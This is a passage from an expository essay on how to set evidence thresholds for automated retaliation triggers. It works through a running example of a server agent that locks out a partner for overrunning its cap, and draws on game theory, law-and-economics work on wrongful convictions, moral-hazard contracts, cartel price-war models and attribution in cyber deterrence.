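The argument also depends on the threat being able to change what the adversary does. Some adversaries will go ahead whatever the punishment, and against them a commitment only adds the harm of retaliation to the harm of the provocation. Sawada and colleagues find that this can make war more likely. In their model, a large enough audience cost commits a defender to fight over something it would otherwise have conceded. That fight never happens if every challenger can be deterred, but if some can't, the defender ends up in wars it would have preferred to avoid. It can still be better off on average, because the same commitment deters other challengers.

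One proposal is for the state to commit only to how it will signal its resolve, leaving open whether it will fight. Before it knows how much it will care about a future dispute, the state fixes a rule for which costly and visible steps it will take at each level of resolve. A law or an automated system could carry out the rule. In the model, when audience costs are too small to prevent bluffing, the rule gives the defender a higher payoff and a lower risk of war than those costs do. But the rule works by revealing the state's resolve to the adversary, so it cannot create a willingness to retaliate where none exists.

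Slantchev warns that when retaliation is fully automatic, even a tiny risk of reacting to an innocent event, such as a satellite falling into the atmosphere, makes disaster certain. This is true only if the system runs indefinitely. Over a limited period, the risk depends on the threshold, and the harm from an error matters as much as its probability. Slantchev also notes that automatic retaliation is common in trade policy, where many countries have procedures that impose tariffs on subsidised imports. A mistaken tariff is expensive, but governments can repay it.

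### Kaplow on evidence thresholds

Courts have a similar problem. American civil courts usually hold a defendant liable if they more likely than not did the act. Kaplow objects that this standard, like any fixed probability of guilt, takes people's behaviour as given. He asks instead how behaviour would change if the court required slightly weaker evidence. Punishment would become more likely for harmful acts, so fewer people would commit them. It would also become more likely for innocent acts that resemble harmful ones, so some people would give those up too, an effect Kaplow calls chilling. In the running example, the partner might stay far below its cap or leave the agreement.

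In one of his examples, weaker evidence requirements raise the expected punishment for a harmful act from 100 to 110. This deters people who would have gained about 105 from an act that does 300 of harm, so each deterred act is a net benefit of 195. In another, the expected punishment for an innocent act rises from 10 to 12, which chills acts worth about 11 to the people who would have done them. On these figures, the change is worthwhile unless it chills about 18 or more innocent acts for every harmful act it deters.

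Kaplow (2013), in *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules*, shows that legal standards can be written as thresholds for a likelihood ratio, which makes them easier to compare. Rearranged in that way, his condition for the best threshold is

likelihood ratio = (innocent acts chilled × value of each) / (harmful acts deterred × net harm of each)

where both counts refer to the same small rise in expected punishment. This looks like the signal detection rule, but the base rate has gone. In its place is the number of people who are close to changing their minds. A million innocent acts have no effect on the threshold if nobody would give them up.

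The best threshold can therefore correspond to any probability of guilt. Kaplow imagines a city where the police ticket parked cars at random and the courts uphold half of the tickets by tossing a coin. Paying the meter offers no protection, so nobody pays, and every upheld ticket is correct. In a legal system that deterred nearly all harmful acts, a far smaller share of punishments would be correct, just as a trigger whose threat always worked would have a precision of zero. Kaplow also finds that requiring stronger evidence can increase the number of wrongful punishments. Each innocent act becomes less likely to be punished, but people may do many more of them once they are less afraid.

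Kaplow's results do not transfer directly to a retaliation trigger. His basic model treats punishment as a payment that involves no loss to society, whereas a lockout hurts both companies and a nuclear strike does far more harm. When punishment is harmful, the number of misfires matters in itself, and the base rate matters again. Kaplow also counts the offender's gain as a benefit to society, which a retaliating agent has no reason to do. Finally, he studies a population whose members stand to gain different amounts, so a small change in the threshold deters a few more of them. He notes that deterrence is nearly all or nothing when everyone would gain about the same, which is closer to the situation of an agent with a single adversary.

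Kaplow's criticism of the usual method, in *Optimal Proof Burdens, Deterrence, and the Chilling of Desirable Behavior*, does carry over. He objects to models that assign a fixed loss to each kind of error, because the loss from an error depends on how people respond to the threshold. He also works out what the threshold would be if only deterrence mattered. Each person chooses between a harmful act and a harmless alternative. Failing to punish the guilty makes the harmful act more attractive, and punishing the innocent makes the alternative less attractive, so both errors weaken deterrence in the same way. The best threshold is then the one with the largest difference between the hit rate and the misfire rate, whatever the base rate and however harmful the act.

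That difference is largest where the likelihood ratio is 1, which in the running example is at a threshold of 2. The signal detection rule gives a much higher threshold, 4.3, for equal costs. With a threshold of 2, the company would lock out an innocent partner for a month after about every six weeks of normal service.

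## How misfires weaken the threat itself

A misfire harms an innocent party and usually the retaliator as well. It also weakens deterrence, because an adversary that expects punishment even when it behaves has less reason to behave. A threshold set too low can therefore fail to deter, as can one set too high.

### Myerson on conditional threats

In *Problems of Credible Strategic Conditionality in Deterrence* (2018), the game theorist Roger Myerson argues that a threat's deterrent value is proportional to the probability that the threatener carries it out after a provocation minus the probability that it does so without one. For a trigger, this is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate (H − F), which statisticians call Youden's J. If both probabilities are 90%, the difference is zero and the threat deters nothing, however frightening it is.

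Myerson, writing about foreign policy, argues against the idea that a state gains from being unpredictable. He accepts that the time and place of a strike should be a surprise, but he argues that the adversary should know as exactly as possible which acts will bring punishment and how severe it will be. A state that hints at war without saying what would start one mainly frightens its allies, who may then look for protection elsewhere.

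The underlying ideas come from the economist Thomas Schelling. In the opening chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he remarks that a threat of massive destruction may deter an enemy only if it comes with an implicit promise not to destroy the enemy if it complies. A state with a great capacity for surprise attack may find that promise hard to make, and its enemy might strike first for fear of losing its weapons.

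Myerson expects a weak state to have more trouble convincing others that it will fight, and a strong state to have more trouble convincing them that it will hold back. He also thinks that voters reward leaders for showing resolve and often mistake reassurance for weakness. Yet reassurance can sometimes work without a threat. If the adversary's provocation would be a reprisal for something the other side did, a believable promise to stop may remove the motive.

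Automating retaliation so that nobody can stop it makes it believable that punishment will follow an alarm, but it does not make the alarm more likely to be right. An adversary worried about wrongful punishment would want evidence about F. It has no reason to care whether a high F comes from an aggressive threatener or from noisy logs.

### The condition for deterrence

Let G be what the adversary gains by provoking, and L what it loses if the trigger fires. If it provokes, its expected result is

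G − H × L

and if it behaves, its expected result is

−F × L

Behaving is at least as good as provoking when

(H − F) × L ≥ G

The left side is the extra punishment that the adversary can expect if it provokes.

Suppose an overrun is worth $5,000 to the partner and a month's lockout costs it $15,000, so that L = 3G. The trigger then deters the partner if H − F is at least one third. At a threshold of 2, where H − F peaks at 95.4%, an overrun adds about $14,300 to the partner's expected loss, far more than the $5,000 it gains. At a threshold of −1, the agent would catch practically every overrun but would also fire on 84% of innocent nights. An overrun would then add only about $2,400 to the expected loss, so the partner would do better to overrun.

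The threat deters this partner if and only if the threshold is between −0.43 and 4.43. At the lower end, the agent retaliates on two-thirds of the nights when the partner hasn't cheated. A company that kept lowering the threshold to look tougher would eventually give its partner a reason to cheat.

If L is too small relative to G, no threshold is good enough. With this detector, H − F never exceeds 95.4%, so L must be at least 1.05 times G. With a much worse detector, whose separation is 1, H − F never exceeds 38%, so L must be at least 2.6 times G.

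The condition assumes that the partner knows H, F and L and cares only about its average result. It also treats the provocation as a single act. If there are several ways to overrun the cap, the condition must hold for each of them, including any that the logs record poorly.

### Wrongful punishment in the economics of law

Ivan Png derived the same condition for courts in 1986. In *Wrongful Convictions Do Lower Deterrence*, Garoupa and Rizzolli (2012) illustrate his result with a $50 fine. If courts convict half of all offenders and no innocent people, the expected fine for a crime is $25, which deters anyone who would gain less than that. If courts also convict 10% of innocent people, the expected fine for staying honest is $5. Committing the crime now adds only $20 to the expected fine, so people who would gain between $20 and $25 are no longer deterred. Raising the share of offenders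 who escape from 50% to 60% would have the same effect.

Later authors have disputed how widely this applies. Lando (2004), in *Does Wrongful Conviction Lower Deterrence?*, separates mistakes about the act from mistakes about identity. A court makes a mistake about the act when it convicts someone of a crime that never happened, for example because a speed camera gave a false reading. It makes a mistake about identity when it convicts the wrong person of a real crime. Someone who doesn't rob a bank can still be convicted of a robbery that somebody else commits, but robbing the bank would not remove that risk. The risk raises H and F by the same amount, so H − F stays the same.

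Garoupa and Rizzolli reply that when a court convicts the wrong person, the real offender usually goes free. In their example, a 10% risk of mistaken identity for everyone lowers the chance of a correct conviction from 50% to 40%, and the deterrent again falls to $20. Lando had considered this effect and thought it small, because even if there were one wrongful conviction for every ten crimes, and 30% of those investigations would otherwise have caught the offender, the expected punishment would fall by only about 3% of the full sentence. In *The effect of type-1 error on deterrence* (2018), Lando and Mungan maintain that mistakes of identity do not in themselves reduce deterrence.

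For the server agent, most mistakes are about the act, since it watches only one partner. But suppose other companies also use the pool, and their overruns are sometimes logged as the partner's. Lando's argument would not fully apply, because the agent cannot lock out a partner twice at once. A partner already facing a lockout for its own overrun loses nothing more when it is also blamed for someone else's. If such mix-ups happen on a share m of nights, H − F shrinks to (1 − m) times its former size. Garoupa and Rizzolli make the same point about courts in a footnote.

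Two reasons for thinking that wrongful convictions matter little in law are weaker for a trigger. Lando observes that many people share the risk of a wrongful conviction. With five murders per 100,000 people, even a court that convicted at random would give each person only a tiny chance of conviction. A trigger with one target puts all the risk on that target. Lando and Mungan add that for many offences a court hears a case only after some harm has occurred, and lawful behaviour rarely causes harm. The server agent, in contrast, judges its partner every night, whether or not any harm has occurred.

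Lando also limits the result for mistakes about the act to choices between obeying and disobeying. A driver who can choose any speed may respond to an unreliable camera by driving well below the limit, so moderate errors can produce more caution than the law requires. If the camera is so unreliable that slowing down hardly affects the reading, the driver might as well speed. Similarly, a partner whose score falls when it uses less of its allowance would have reason to be extra cautious if the logs were moderately unreliable, but to abandon that caution if they were bad enough.

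Wrongful punishment may also weaken deterrence more than the condition implies, because people dislike risk. Rizzolli and Stanca (2012), in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, point out that an innocent person who pays a fine ends up poorer than a thief who pays the same fine and keeps the loot. If a euro matters more to people when they have less money, the fine hurts the innocent person more, so an increase in F weakens deterrence more than an equal fall in H.

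They tested this with students in Milan who could steal €10 from another participant and might have to pay a €10 fine. In the first study, 48 students made the decision repeatedly under different error rates:

| Thieves who escape | Innocent people fined | Students who stole |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 29% |
| 25% | 25% | 77% |
| 50% | 0% | 81% |
| 0% | 50% | 86.5% |

In the first row, (H − F) × L equals G, so a student who cared only about money would have been indifferent. In the other three, stealing was worth €5 on average. Those three rows are equivalent under the condition, and their results are fairly close.

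The second study had 144 new students, who each made only one decision. When half of thieves escaped, 75% stole, compared with 92% when half of innocent people paid the fine. The gap disappeared when Rizzolli and Stanca adjusted the students' starting money so that stealing offered the same gain in utility in both cases. This suggests that the students were responding to the risk of being left with little, and that resentment of unfair punishment played no detectable part. The sums were small and the error rates were far higher than any sensible trigger would have, so the experiment is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

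The two errors also carry equal weight only if innocent and guilty people receive the same punishment. Sarel (2020), in *Do Wrongfully Convicted Defendants Receive Higher Punishments?*, models deterrence as the expected punishment of the guilty minus the expected punishment of the innocent. Judges who doubt a defendant's guilt may still convict but impose a lighter sentence, and Sarel finds that Americans who were later exonerated had received lower sentences than other convicts. Such leniency preserves some deterrence, but it fails when an innocent person looks very guilty. Among the exonerated, stronger evidence was associated with longer sentences.

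Frequent mistakes can also reduce L. *Wrongful Convictions, Deterrence, and Stigma Dilution* describes a model in which a criminal record damages a person's reputation less when many people with records are innocent. If other companies knew that 94% of the server agent's lockouts were mistakes, as at threshold 3 in the earlier calculation, a lockout would hardly harm the partner's standing with them.

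### How high the threshold can go

To deter this partner, the company needs (H − F) × L to be at least G. If that is its only aim, it gains nothing from making H − F any larger than this requires, and it should keep F as small as possible within that limit. F falls as the threshold rises, so the best threshold is the highest one that still deters the partner.

With L = 3G, that threshold is about 4.43. The misfire rate is then about 0.0005%, or one misfire in roughly 580 years, compared with eight a year at threshold 2. If a lockout costs the company $10,000, its expected loss from misfires is about $17 a year, down from about $5,000 at threshold 3. The agent would miss two overruns out of three, but a one-in-three chance of losing $15,000 is enough to cancel a gain of $5,000.

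*Deterrence vs Judicial Error* suggests that the standard of proof in common law countries may maximize people's incentives to behave well, while the higher standard in civil law countries may reflect a compromise between incentives and avoiding errors. Choosing the highest threshold that deters goes further than this compromise towards avoiding wrongful punishment.

Employers face a similar problem when they decide how good an employee's results must be to earn a bonus. *Monitoring with Rich Data* (Frick, Iijima and Ishii, 2023) models an employer who sees many noisy signals of what a worker did and can base pay on them in any way. As the number of signals grows, a contract with two wage levels approaches the ideal outcome at the same exponential rate as the best possible contract. Pay that rises in proportion to measured performance does much worse. The two-level contract achieves this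 rate only if the pass mark is as low as it can be while still giving workers reason to do the job. When data is plentiful, the main source of waste is denying the higher wage to workers who did their job.

The theorem does not establish how well such a contract performs with a given amount of data, although in an example with normally distributed noise it starts to approach the ideal with moderate amounts. The rate depends only on the kind of shirking that is hardest to distinguish from proper work. For the server agent, the relevant hit rate is therefore the one for the overruns that are hardest to detect. If the partner could disguise an overrun so that it raised the average score by only 3.5, a threshold of 4.43 would be too high, because the hit rate would fall from 33% to 18% and the partner would gain by cheating.

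A more accurate detector always helps with this design problem. If its ROC curve lies above the old one, the company can catch more overruns at the same misfire rate, which leaves room to raise the threshold. But *Accuracy and Preferences for Legal Error* (Mungan, Obidzinski and Oytana, 2023) shows that for a court that only wants to maximize deterrence, greater accuracy under some conditions raises the rate of wrongful convictions at which deterrence is strongest.

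### Why harsher punishment can do less harm

The threshold could rise further if the lockout lasted longer. If the partner's loss grows in proportion to the length of the lockout, a 100-day lockout would cost it $50,000, or 10G, and H − F would need to be only 10%. The table gives the highest threshold that deters the partner at four levels of punishment.

| Loss from punishment | H − F needed | Threshold | Average wait between misfires | Innocent partner's expected loss per year |
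|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2G ($10,000) | 50% | 4.00 | 86 years | $116 |
| 3G ($15,000) | 33% | 4.43 | 580 years | $26 |
| 10G ($50,000) | 10% | 5.28 | 43,000 years | $1.17 |
| 100G ($500,000) | 1% | 6.33 | 22 million years | 2 cents |

Going from 3G to 10G makes the punishment 3.3 times as severe, while the misfire rate falls from about 0.0005% to about 0.000006%, which makes misfires about 74 times as rare. The innocent partner's expected loss therefore falls by a factor of about 22. If the company's costs also grow in proportion to the length of the lockout, its expected loss falls from about $17 a year to less than $1.

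To see why, set the punishment at exactly the level that deters, so that L = G/(H − F). The expected harm from misfires at each check is then

F × L = G / (H/F − 1)

This harm depends only on the likelihood ratio H/F. With normally distributed noise, the ratio keeps growing as the threshold rises, from about 16,000 at threshold 4 to about 1.6 million at threshold 5.28. A company that punishes only when the evidence is that strong will almost never punish an innocent partner, and it can punish more severely to make up for the overruns it misses.

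This applies a result from *The Theory of Moral Hazard and Unobservable Behaviour*, which the economist James Mirrlees wrote in 1975 (Mirrlees 1999). He studies an employer or other principal who sees only the uncertain results of an agent's actions. He gives conditions under which a contract based on those results can come arbitrarily close to the first-best outcome, which is what the principal could achieve by observing the agent directly.

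Bengt Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (Holmström, 2016), explains a simpler case in which a worker's output equals effort plus a random amount between 0 and 1. A worker who makes the required effort can't produce less than a certain amount, so lower output proves slacking. The employer can set a severe penalty for such output at no cost, because diligent workers never incur it. If the noise is normally distributed, no result is proof of slacking, but a sufficiently low one comes close. The slides for the lecture (Holmström, 2018) describe Mirrlees's example as punishing very rare failures very severely.

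Holmström also points out that, under the best contract, the principal treats results as evidence, as a statistician would, and punishes those with a low likelihood ratio in favour of hard work, even though the principal already knows that the agent worked hard because the contract gave the agent a reason to. Likewise, the owner of a trigger that deters perfectly knows that the partner has behaved, but the rule must still punish the strongest evidence of guilt, or the partner would have no reason to behave.

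Courts also tend to ask for stronger evidence when penalties are heavier. Rasmusen (1995) assumes in a model of punishment that a heavier penalty makes each false conviction more harmful and extra care by the court more worthwhile. Sarel cites experiments and historical evidence that harsher penalties make people less willing to convict. If convictions fall faster than penalties rise, deterrence declines. An automatic trigger keeps the same threshold unless its owner changes it. If the owner lengthens the lockout without raising the threshold, each misfire harms innocent partners more, and there are no fewer misfires to offset the added harm.

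### What the result depends on

The owner must be able to increase the adversary's loss. The server partner can lose only what it has, and it may leave the agreement if the possible penalty becomes too alarming. Frick and colleagues consider a strict minimum on what an employer can pay. Under that limit, contracts with two wage levels still do as well as any other kind, but all contracts approach the ideal more slowly.

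A harsh punishment can also encourage a worse provocation. Schelling notes that an enemy who decides to defy a threat of all-out retaliation has every incentive to start with an all-out attack, because a smaller one would bring the same response. Similarly, a partner facing a 100-day lockout for any overrun may decide that if it cheats at all, it should take as many servers as it can. The larger gain would raise G, and the threshold calculated for an ordinary overrun might no longer deter the partner.

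The adversary must also understand the rule. Holmström assumes that both sides agree on how likely each result is. At a threshold of 5.28, a partner that overran its cap on five nights would have a 59% chance of escaping punishment on all five, and it might conclude that the agent was switched off. At a threshold of 3, that chance would be about 1 in 10,000. Very rare, very severe punishment therefore depends more on what the partner believes in advance, because the partner will seldom see it. Schelling adds that threats often cannot control madmen or small children.

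A partner that understands the rule well may exploit it. Holmström warns in his slides that the agent can game the dynamic version of Mirrlees's scheme, in which it acts repeatedly. If the server agent punished only extreme monthly totals, a partner whose total was still low after three weeks could safely exceed its cap in the fourth. Myerson worries more generally that an adversary will find an unforeseen way to satisfy any formal condition while doing just as much harm. He suggests responses that vary continuously with the adversary's behaviour, which is nearly the opposite of a single enormous penalty at an extreme threshold.

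The calculation also depends on accurate error rates, which become harder to obtain as the threshold rises. If the standard deviation of the noise were 1.1 instead of 1, misfires would be 1.5 times as common as the company thought at threshold 2, 6 times as common at 4.43, and about 12 times as common at 5.28. The company would need about 128,000 years of nightly checks without a misfire to show with 95% confidence that the misfire rate at 5.28 is as low as the table implies. A threshold at the top of the deterring range would also stop deterring if the hit rate turned out lower than expected, so a cautious owner would choose a somewhat lower threshold and accept more misfires.

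Even accurate measurements of ordinary noise do not establish how likely extreme errors are. Under a bell curve, which has thin tails, very large errors are extremely rare. If the probability of a large error instead falls exponentially (a Laplace distribution), with the same standard deviation and separation, H/F never exceeds about 286. Once the punishment is more than about twice the partner's gain, making it harsher reduces the frequency of misfires by the same factor as it increases the harm from each one, so the innocent partner's expected loss stays at about $6,400 a year. If large errors are more common still, as with a power law, H/F eventually falls back towards 1 as the threshold rises, and harsher punishment increases the expected harm.

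Faults do the same thing more abruptly. Suppose a software error makes the agent fire on one night in 10,000, regardless of the score. This barely affects deterrence, because the error is equally likely whether or not the partner overran its cap. But F can no longer fall below 1 in 10,000, or about one misfire in 27 years, however high the threshold. An innocent partner's expected loss is now about $570 a year with a punishment of 3G, about $1,800 with 10G, and about $18,000 with 100G. The least harmful punishment that still deters is about 2.1 times the partner's gain, at a threshold of 4.06, and it costs an innocent partner about $480 a year. To reduce the harm much further, the company would have to make the fault rarer.

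## How the threshold changes the number of provocations

The partner chooses when to overrun its cap and takes the risk of a lockout into account, so changing the threshold will usually change the base rate too. The running example has so far used a simpler assumption, that the partner overruns on one night in 10,000 whatever the threshold.

A partner that gains $5,000 from an overrun and loses $15,000 from a lockout never overruns while the threshold is between −0.43 and 4.43, because the risk of a lockout deters it. The base rate is then zero, so every lockout is a mistake. A manager who reviewed the record would find only false alarms and might propose ignoring them. If the company did so and the partner found out, the partner would overrun every night and every alarm would be correct.

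### A base rate that depends on the threshold

With a fixed gain, the partner either never overruns or always does. Suppose instead that its gain varies from night to night. It usually has little use for extra servers, but occasionally a rush job makes them very valuable. The chance that the gain exceeds g dollars is e^(−g/1,368), which makes the average gain $1,368. The partner overruns when its gain exceeds the extra punishment it expects, (H − F) × $15,000. At threshold 3 this punishment is about $12,600, and the gain exceeds it on one night in 10,000, which is the base rate used so far.

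The last column adds $50,000 for each overrun to $10,000 for each lockout, and treats every night of the year as a check.

| Threshold | Extra punishment expected | Overruns | Precision if the base rate stayed at 1 in 10,000 | Actual precision | Company's yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $14,300 | once in 96 years | 0.4% | 0.1% | $84,000 |
| 3 | $12,600 | once in 27 years | 6% | 6% | $7,000 |
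| 4 | $7,500 | 1.5 a year | 61% | 98.5% | $84,000 |
| 5 | $2,400 | 64 a year | 98% | over 99.99% | $3.3 million |

If a company raised its threshold from 3 to 4 to improve precision, overruns would become about 40 times as common. Precision would therefore rise to 98.5%, compared with 61% if the overrun rate stayed the same. The company would lose about 12 times as much money, but anyone who judged the trigger by its precision would call the change a success. The cheapest threshold in this example is about 3.15, where 87% of lockouts are still imposed on an innocent partner.

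These results depend heavily on how the partner's gains vary, which the company can't observe. The logs look the same whether the partner was tempted but held back or had no use for the servers that night. If its gain never exceeded $7,000, threshold 4 would deter every overrun and cost the company only about $116 a year. Ten quiet years at threshold 3 would fit either case. To tell the two cases apart, the company would have to raise the threshold and see whether overruns increased.

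### Price wars in which nobody has cheated

Economists encountered this problem when studying cartels. Cartel members agree to restrict output to keep prices high, but each could earn more by secretly producing extra. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) studies firms that cannot see one another's output. They see only the market price, which also moves with random changes in demand, so a low price could be due to cheating or to weak demand.

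The firms agree on a trigger price. While the market price stays at or above it, each firm produces its share of the restricted output. When the price falls below it, every firm switches to Cournot competition for a fixed number of periods, producing the output that is best for itself given what the others produce. Profits drop for everyone, and to outsiders it looks like a price war. Then the firms go back to restricting output until the price next falls below the trigger.

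Let δ be the discount factor, the value today of one unit of profit in the next period. Let N be the number of periods a price war lasts, g the extra profit per period from colluding, and F the chance that the price falls below the trigger when every firm has complied. In this notation, Green and Porter's formula for a firm's total expected profit is

value of colluding = value of competing forever + g / (1 − δ + (δ − δ^(N+1)) × F)

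If F were zero, the denominator would be 1 − δ. Mistaken price wars increase it, and more frequent or longer ones increase it more.

A firm can raise its output by any amount, so the incentive condition concerns small changes. At the agreed output,

extra profit from producing slightly more = rise in the chance of a price war × loss from a price war

This resembles the condition for deterring a single provocation, except that small changes replace the difference between H and F. If the left side were larger, each firm would produce more than its share.

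When the condition holds for every firm, nobody ever cheats. Each firm can work out how much it is best for the others to produce, so it knows that a low price reflects weak demand. The firms still respond to a low price by expanding output, because expanding is each firm's best choice once the others have done so. This response also makes sense for the group, since every member would have a reason to cheat in the next period if the cartel ignored low prices.

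The cartel therefore doesn't need the kind of commitment that the server company needs, because a firm in a price war is already making its best response to the others, while a lockout leaves the company $10,000 worse off whatever the partner has done. This holds only if each firm decides alone. Green and Porter's model has no stage at which the members could meet and call off a war. If they could, they would all gain from calling it off, and they would seem to have little reason to fear the next one.

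Green and Porter also argue that recurring price wars can be part of how a successful cartel works. Many people had taken them as a sign that firms kept trying and failing to form a cartel, and concluded that the authorities had no need to step in. In an earlier model by James Friedman, in which firms know demand exactly, the threat of a price war is enough and no war ever happens. When demand is uncertain, occasional wars are needed to keep the threat credible.

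A cartel can also make its price wars rarer or shorter by restricting output less. Green and Porter cite Porter's result that the most profitable cartel of this kind doesn't restrict output as far as a monopoly would. It gives up some profit in normal times so that its members are less tempted to cheat. The server company might similarly set a looser cap. An overrun would then be worth less to the partner, so a shorter lockout would be enough to deter it.

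### What temporary and permanent punishment cost

Suppose two parties each earn 1 a period while they cooperate and 0 during a punishment, and that cheating brings an extra 1 in the period when it happens. The discount factor is 0.99, so a payoff in the next period counts for 99% of the same payoff now. A 1% chance each period that the relationship ends for some outside reason would have the same effect. Cooperation with no misfires would be worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. With misfires, its value is

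V = 1 / (1 − δ + (δ − δ^(N+1)) × F)

and cheating does not pay if

1 ≤ (H − F) × (δ − δ^(N+1)) × V

The right side is the rise in the chance of punishment, multiplied by what N periods of punishment cost.

At threshold 3, one period of punishment isn't enough to deter cheating. It lowers a cheater's payoff by about 0.99, and cheating raises the chance of it by 84 percentage points, so the expected loss is 0.83. Two periods bring the expected loss to 1.65, which is more than a cheater gains. With two periods, misfires reduce the value of cooperation from 100 to 99.7. If the punishment were permanent, misfires would reduce it to about 88.

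Misfires come about once in 740 periods, and the relationship would otherwise last 100 periods on average, so there is a 12% chance that a misfire ends it before anything else does. The extra severity adds no deterrence at this threshold, because two periods of retaliation already deter all cheating.

| Threshold | Shortest punishment that deters | Value lost to misfires | Value lost if punishment is permanent |
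|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 periods | 4.3% | 69% |
| 3 | 2 periods | 0.3% | 12% |
| 4 | 3 periods | 0.01% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 7 periods | 0.0002% | 0.003% |

At any one threshold, the shortest punishment that works causes the smallest loss. But permanent punishment at threshold 5 causes a much smaller loss than two periods of punishment at threshold 3, so an owner who can choose both the threshold and the length has to compare combinations.

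### Why an optimal cartel punishes rarely and severely

Green and Porter considered only punishments in which firms compete as usual for a fixed time. Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1986), in *Optimal cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring*, dropped that restriction and looked for the best arrangement in which all firms behave alike. They found that one of the best arrangements needs only two output levels and two sets of prices. Firms produce the first amount as long as the price falls in the first set. When it doesn't, they switch to the second amount until the price leaves the second set, so the length of the punishment depends on prices during it.

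*The Green-Porter model and APS(1986)* (2005), a blog post, quotes Pearce's later explanation of this result. Porter had already found that when punishment means ordinary competition, it is often best to make it permanent. The efficient cartel reserves the worst available punishment for the prices that best distinguish cheating from compliance. If it punished more often and less severely, it would have to include prices that are weaker evidence of cheating, and it would punish compliance more often for each cheater it deterred.

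In *Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1990) extended the method to a wide class of repeated games. They treat each period as a single game in which the prize is a promise about future payoffs, and every promise must be one the players would keep. They show that players can limit themselves to extreme promises, which they call the "bang-bang" property, and that under certain conditions efficient play requires extreme promises. They also prove that the range of average payoffs the players can reach grows as the players become more patient.

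In the example, two periods of punishment still deter at thresholds up to about 3.98, where misfires reduce the value of cooperation by 0.007%. Permanent punishment still deters at thresholds up to about 6.32, where misfires reduce it by about a millionth of 1%. With normally distributed noise, the harsher rule loses thousands of times less value, for the same reason that a longer lockout with a higher threshold did less harm to an innocent partner.

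It also fails for the same reason. Suppose a software fault makes the trigger fire in one period in 10,000, whatever the score. The two-period rule now loses about 0.03% and the permanent rule about 1%, so the ranking reverses. The proofs assume the players know how likely each signal is. An owner who is unsure of these probabilities has good reason to prefer a punishment that ends.

### Price wars in the laboratory

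Repeated games have many equilibria, and the theory doesn't predict which one people will settle on. In a 2008 working paper, *The Role of Information and Monitoring on Collusion*, Rojas tested this with 288 students at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. Each played 33 rounds with the same anonymous partner and chose between low output (cooperating) and high output (cheating). On average, demand was normal in 60% of rounds, high in 20% and low in 20%.

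In one version, the students saw only their own profits. A player who cooperated and earned 2.10 could not tell whether demand had been low or demand had been normal and the partner had cheated. Under Rojas's two sets of payoffs, both players cooperated in 31% and 41% of rounds. When players learned the state of demand after each round, and so could work out what their partner had done, the figures were 59% and 71%.

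Rojas then compared the choices with price wars of different lengths, each starting after a bad signal. Permanent wars fitted best, correctly predicting 62% of outcomes under one set of payoffs and 72% under the other, compared with about 50% for three-round wars. Rules in which a player never cooperates again after a bad enough signal also best explained individual choices.

This casts doubt on temporary wars as a description of what people do, though it doesn't refute Green and Porter, whose theory also allows permanent ones. But the evidence has weaknesses. Cooperation declined over the session in every version, and a prediction of permanent war may fit any steady decline fairly well. In a game of 33 rounds, a long temporary war can also look permanent. The prediction of permanent war also fit better under the payoffs for which cooperation could not last in theory, although Rojas found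 that this conflict disappears after accounting for the students' dislike of risk.

The working paper also concluded that seeing a rival's past choices helps collusion and that knowing demand in advance does not. The published version, *The Role of Demand Information and Monitoring on Tacit Collusion* (Rojas, 2012), reports that knowing demand may help more, especially once players have experience. Because the results changed this much between versions, they are a weak basis for any general rule about how people punish.

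If people do tend towards permanent punishment, a misfire could do more damage than the rule's owner intends. The server agent can lift its lockout after a month, but it can't make the partner's managers trust the agreement again. In the example, if the other side responded to a two-period punishment by never cooperating again, the loss would be 12% rather than 0.3%.

### When there are several possible attackers

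Green and Porter's firms all sell the same product, so they cannot single out a suspect and have to punish the whole industry. A state that suffers a cyberattack can choose whom to punish, but it may choose wrongly. In 1998, the United States traced intrusions into its military computers to Abu Dhabi, blamed Iraq and sent a strike team. The intruders were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) recounts this case and models the problem.

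The model has one defender and n possible attackers. With some probability, one of the attackers gets an opportunity to strike and decides whether to take it. The defender then sees a signal. A null signal means that everything looks normal. The other signals suggest, more or less strongly, that a particular attacker has struck. The defender then decides whom to retaliate against, if anyone.

An attacker gains x from an attack and loses 1 if the defender retaliates against it. The defender loses K from an attack. Retaliating against the guilty party gives the defender y, and retaliating against an innocent one gives it y − 1, which is negative. Each side knows its own value, x or y, but only the likely range of the other's. Because y is not negative, the defender has no reason to spare an attacker it is sure about. The model therefore leaves out the problem of threats that nobody would want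 to carry out and covers only the problem of not knowing whom to punish.

Each side follows a cut-off rule. An attacker with an opportunity attacks if

x > the sum, over all signals, of (chance of the signal if it attacks − chance if nobody attacks) × chance of retaliation against it after that signal

The right side is H − F again, added up over several kinds of alarm. After a given signal, the defender retaliates against an attacker if

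y > the probability that this attacker is innocent

That probability depends on how often each attacker attacks, which depends on how often the defender retaliates, which in turn depends on the probability. In equilibrium all three are consistent with one another, so the base rate has to be solved for along with the rest and can't be looked up beforehand.

### How one attacker's aggression emboldens the others

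Suppose two partners, A and B, share the server pool, and the logs attribute an overrun to the right partner 80% of the time. If both overrun equally often, there is an 80% chance that an overrun logged under B's name is B's. If A begins to overrun four times as often as B, that chance falls to 50%, because A's wrongly attributed overruns are now as common as B's correctly attributed ones. An agent that locked a partner out only when it was at least 75% sure would stop locking B out. B could then overrun more often, even though neither B's gains from overrunning nor the accuracy of the logs had changed.

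Baliga and colleagues prove that this happens generally when the defender has not committed to a rule. If one attacker becomes more aggressive, all the others attack at least as often as before. B's total risk of punishment may rise, because A's extra overruns create more chances for a mistake. Like the risk from Lando's mistakes about identity, this added risk doesn't deter B.

States exploit this. According to American officials, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses to attack the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics, when North Korea was already a suspect because of earlier hacks. When the model is extended to let one attacker imitate others, that attacker prefers to imitate those that are more aggressive or easier to detect and identify, because a signal that points to them is more convincing.

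The effect doesn't have to feed on itself until everyone attacks, and the model has only one equilibrium. How suspect each attacker is depends on how often it attacks relative to the others. If all of them doubled their attacks, each would be as suspect relative to the others as before, and false alarms would make up a smaller share of all alarms, so the defender would have no reason to retaliate less.

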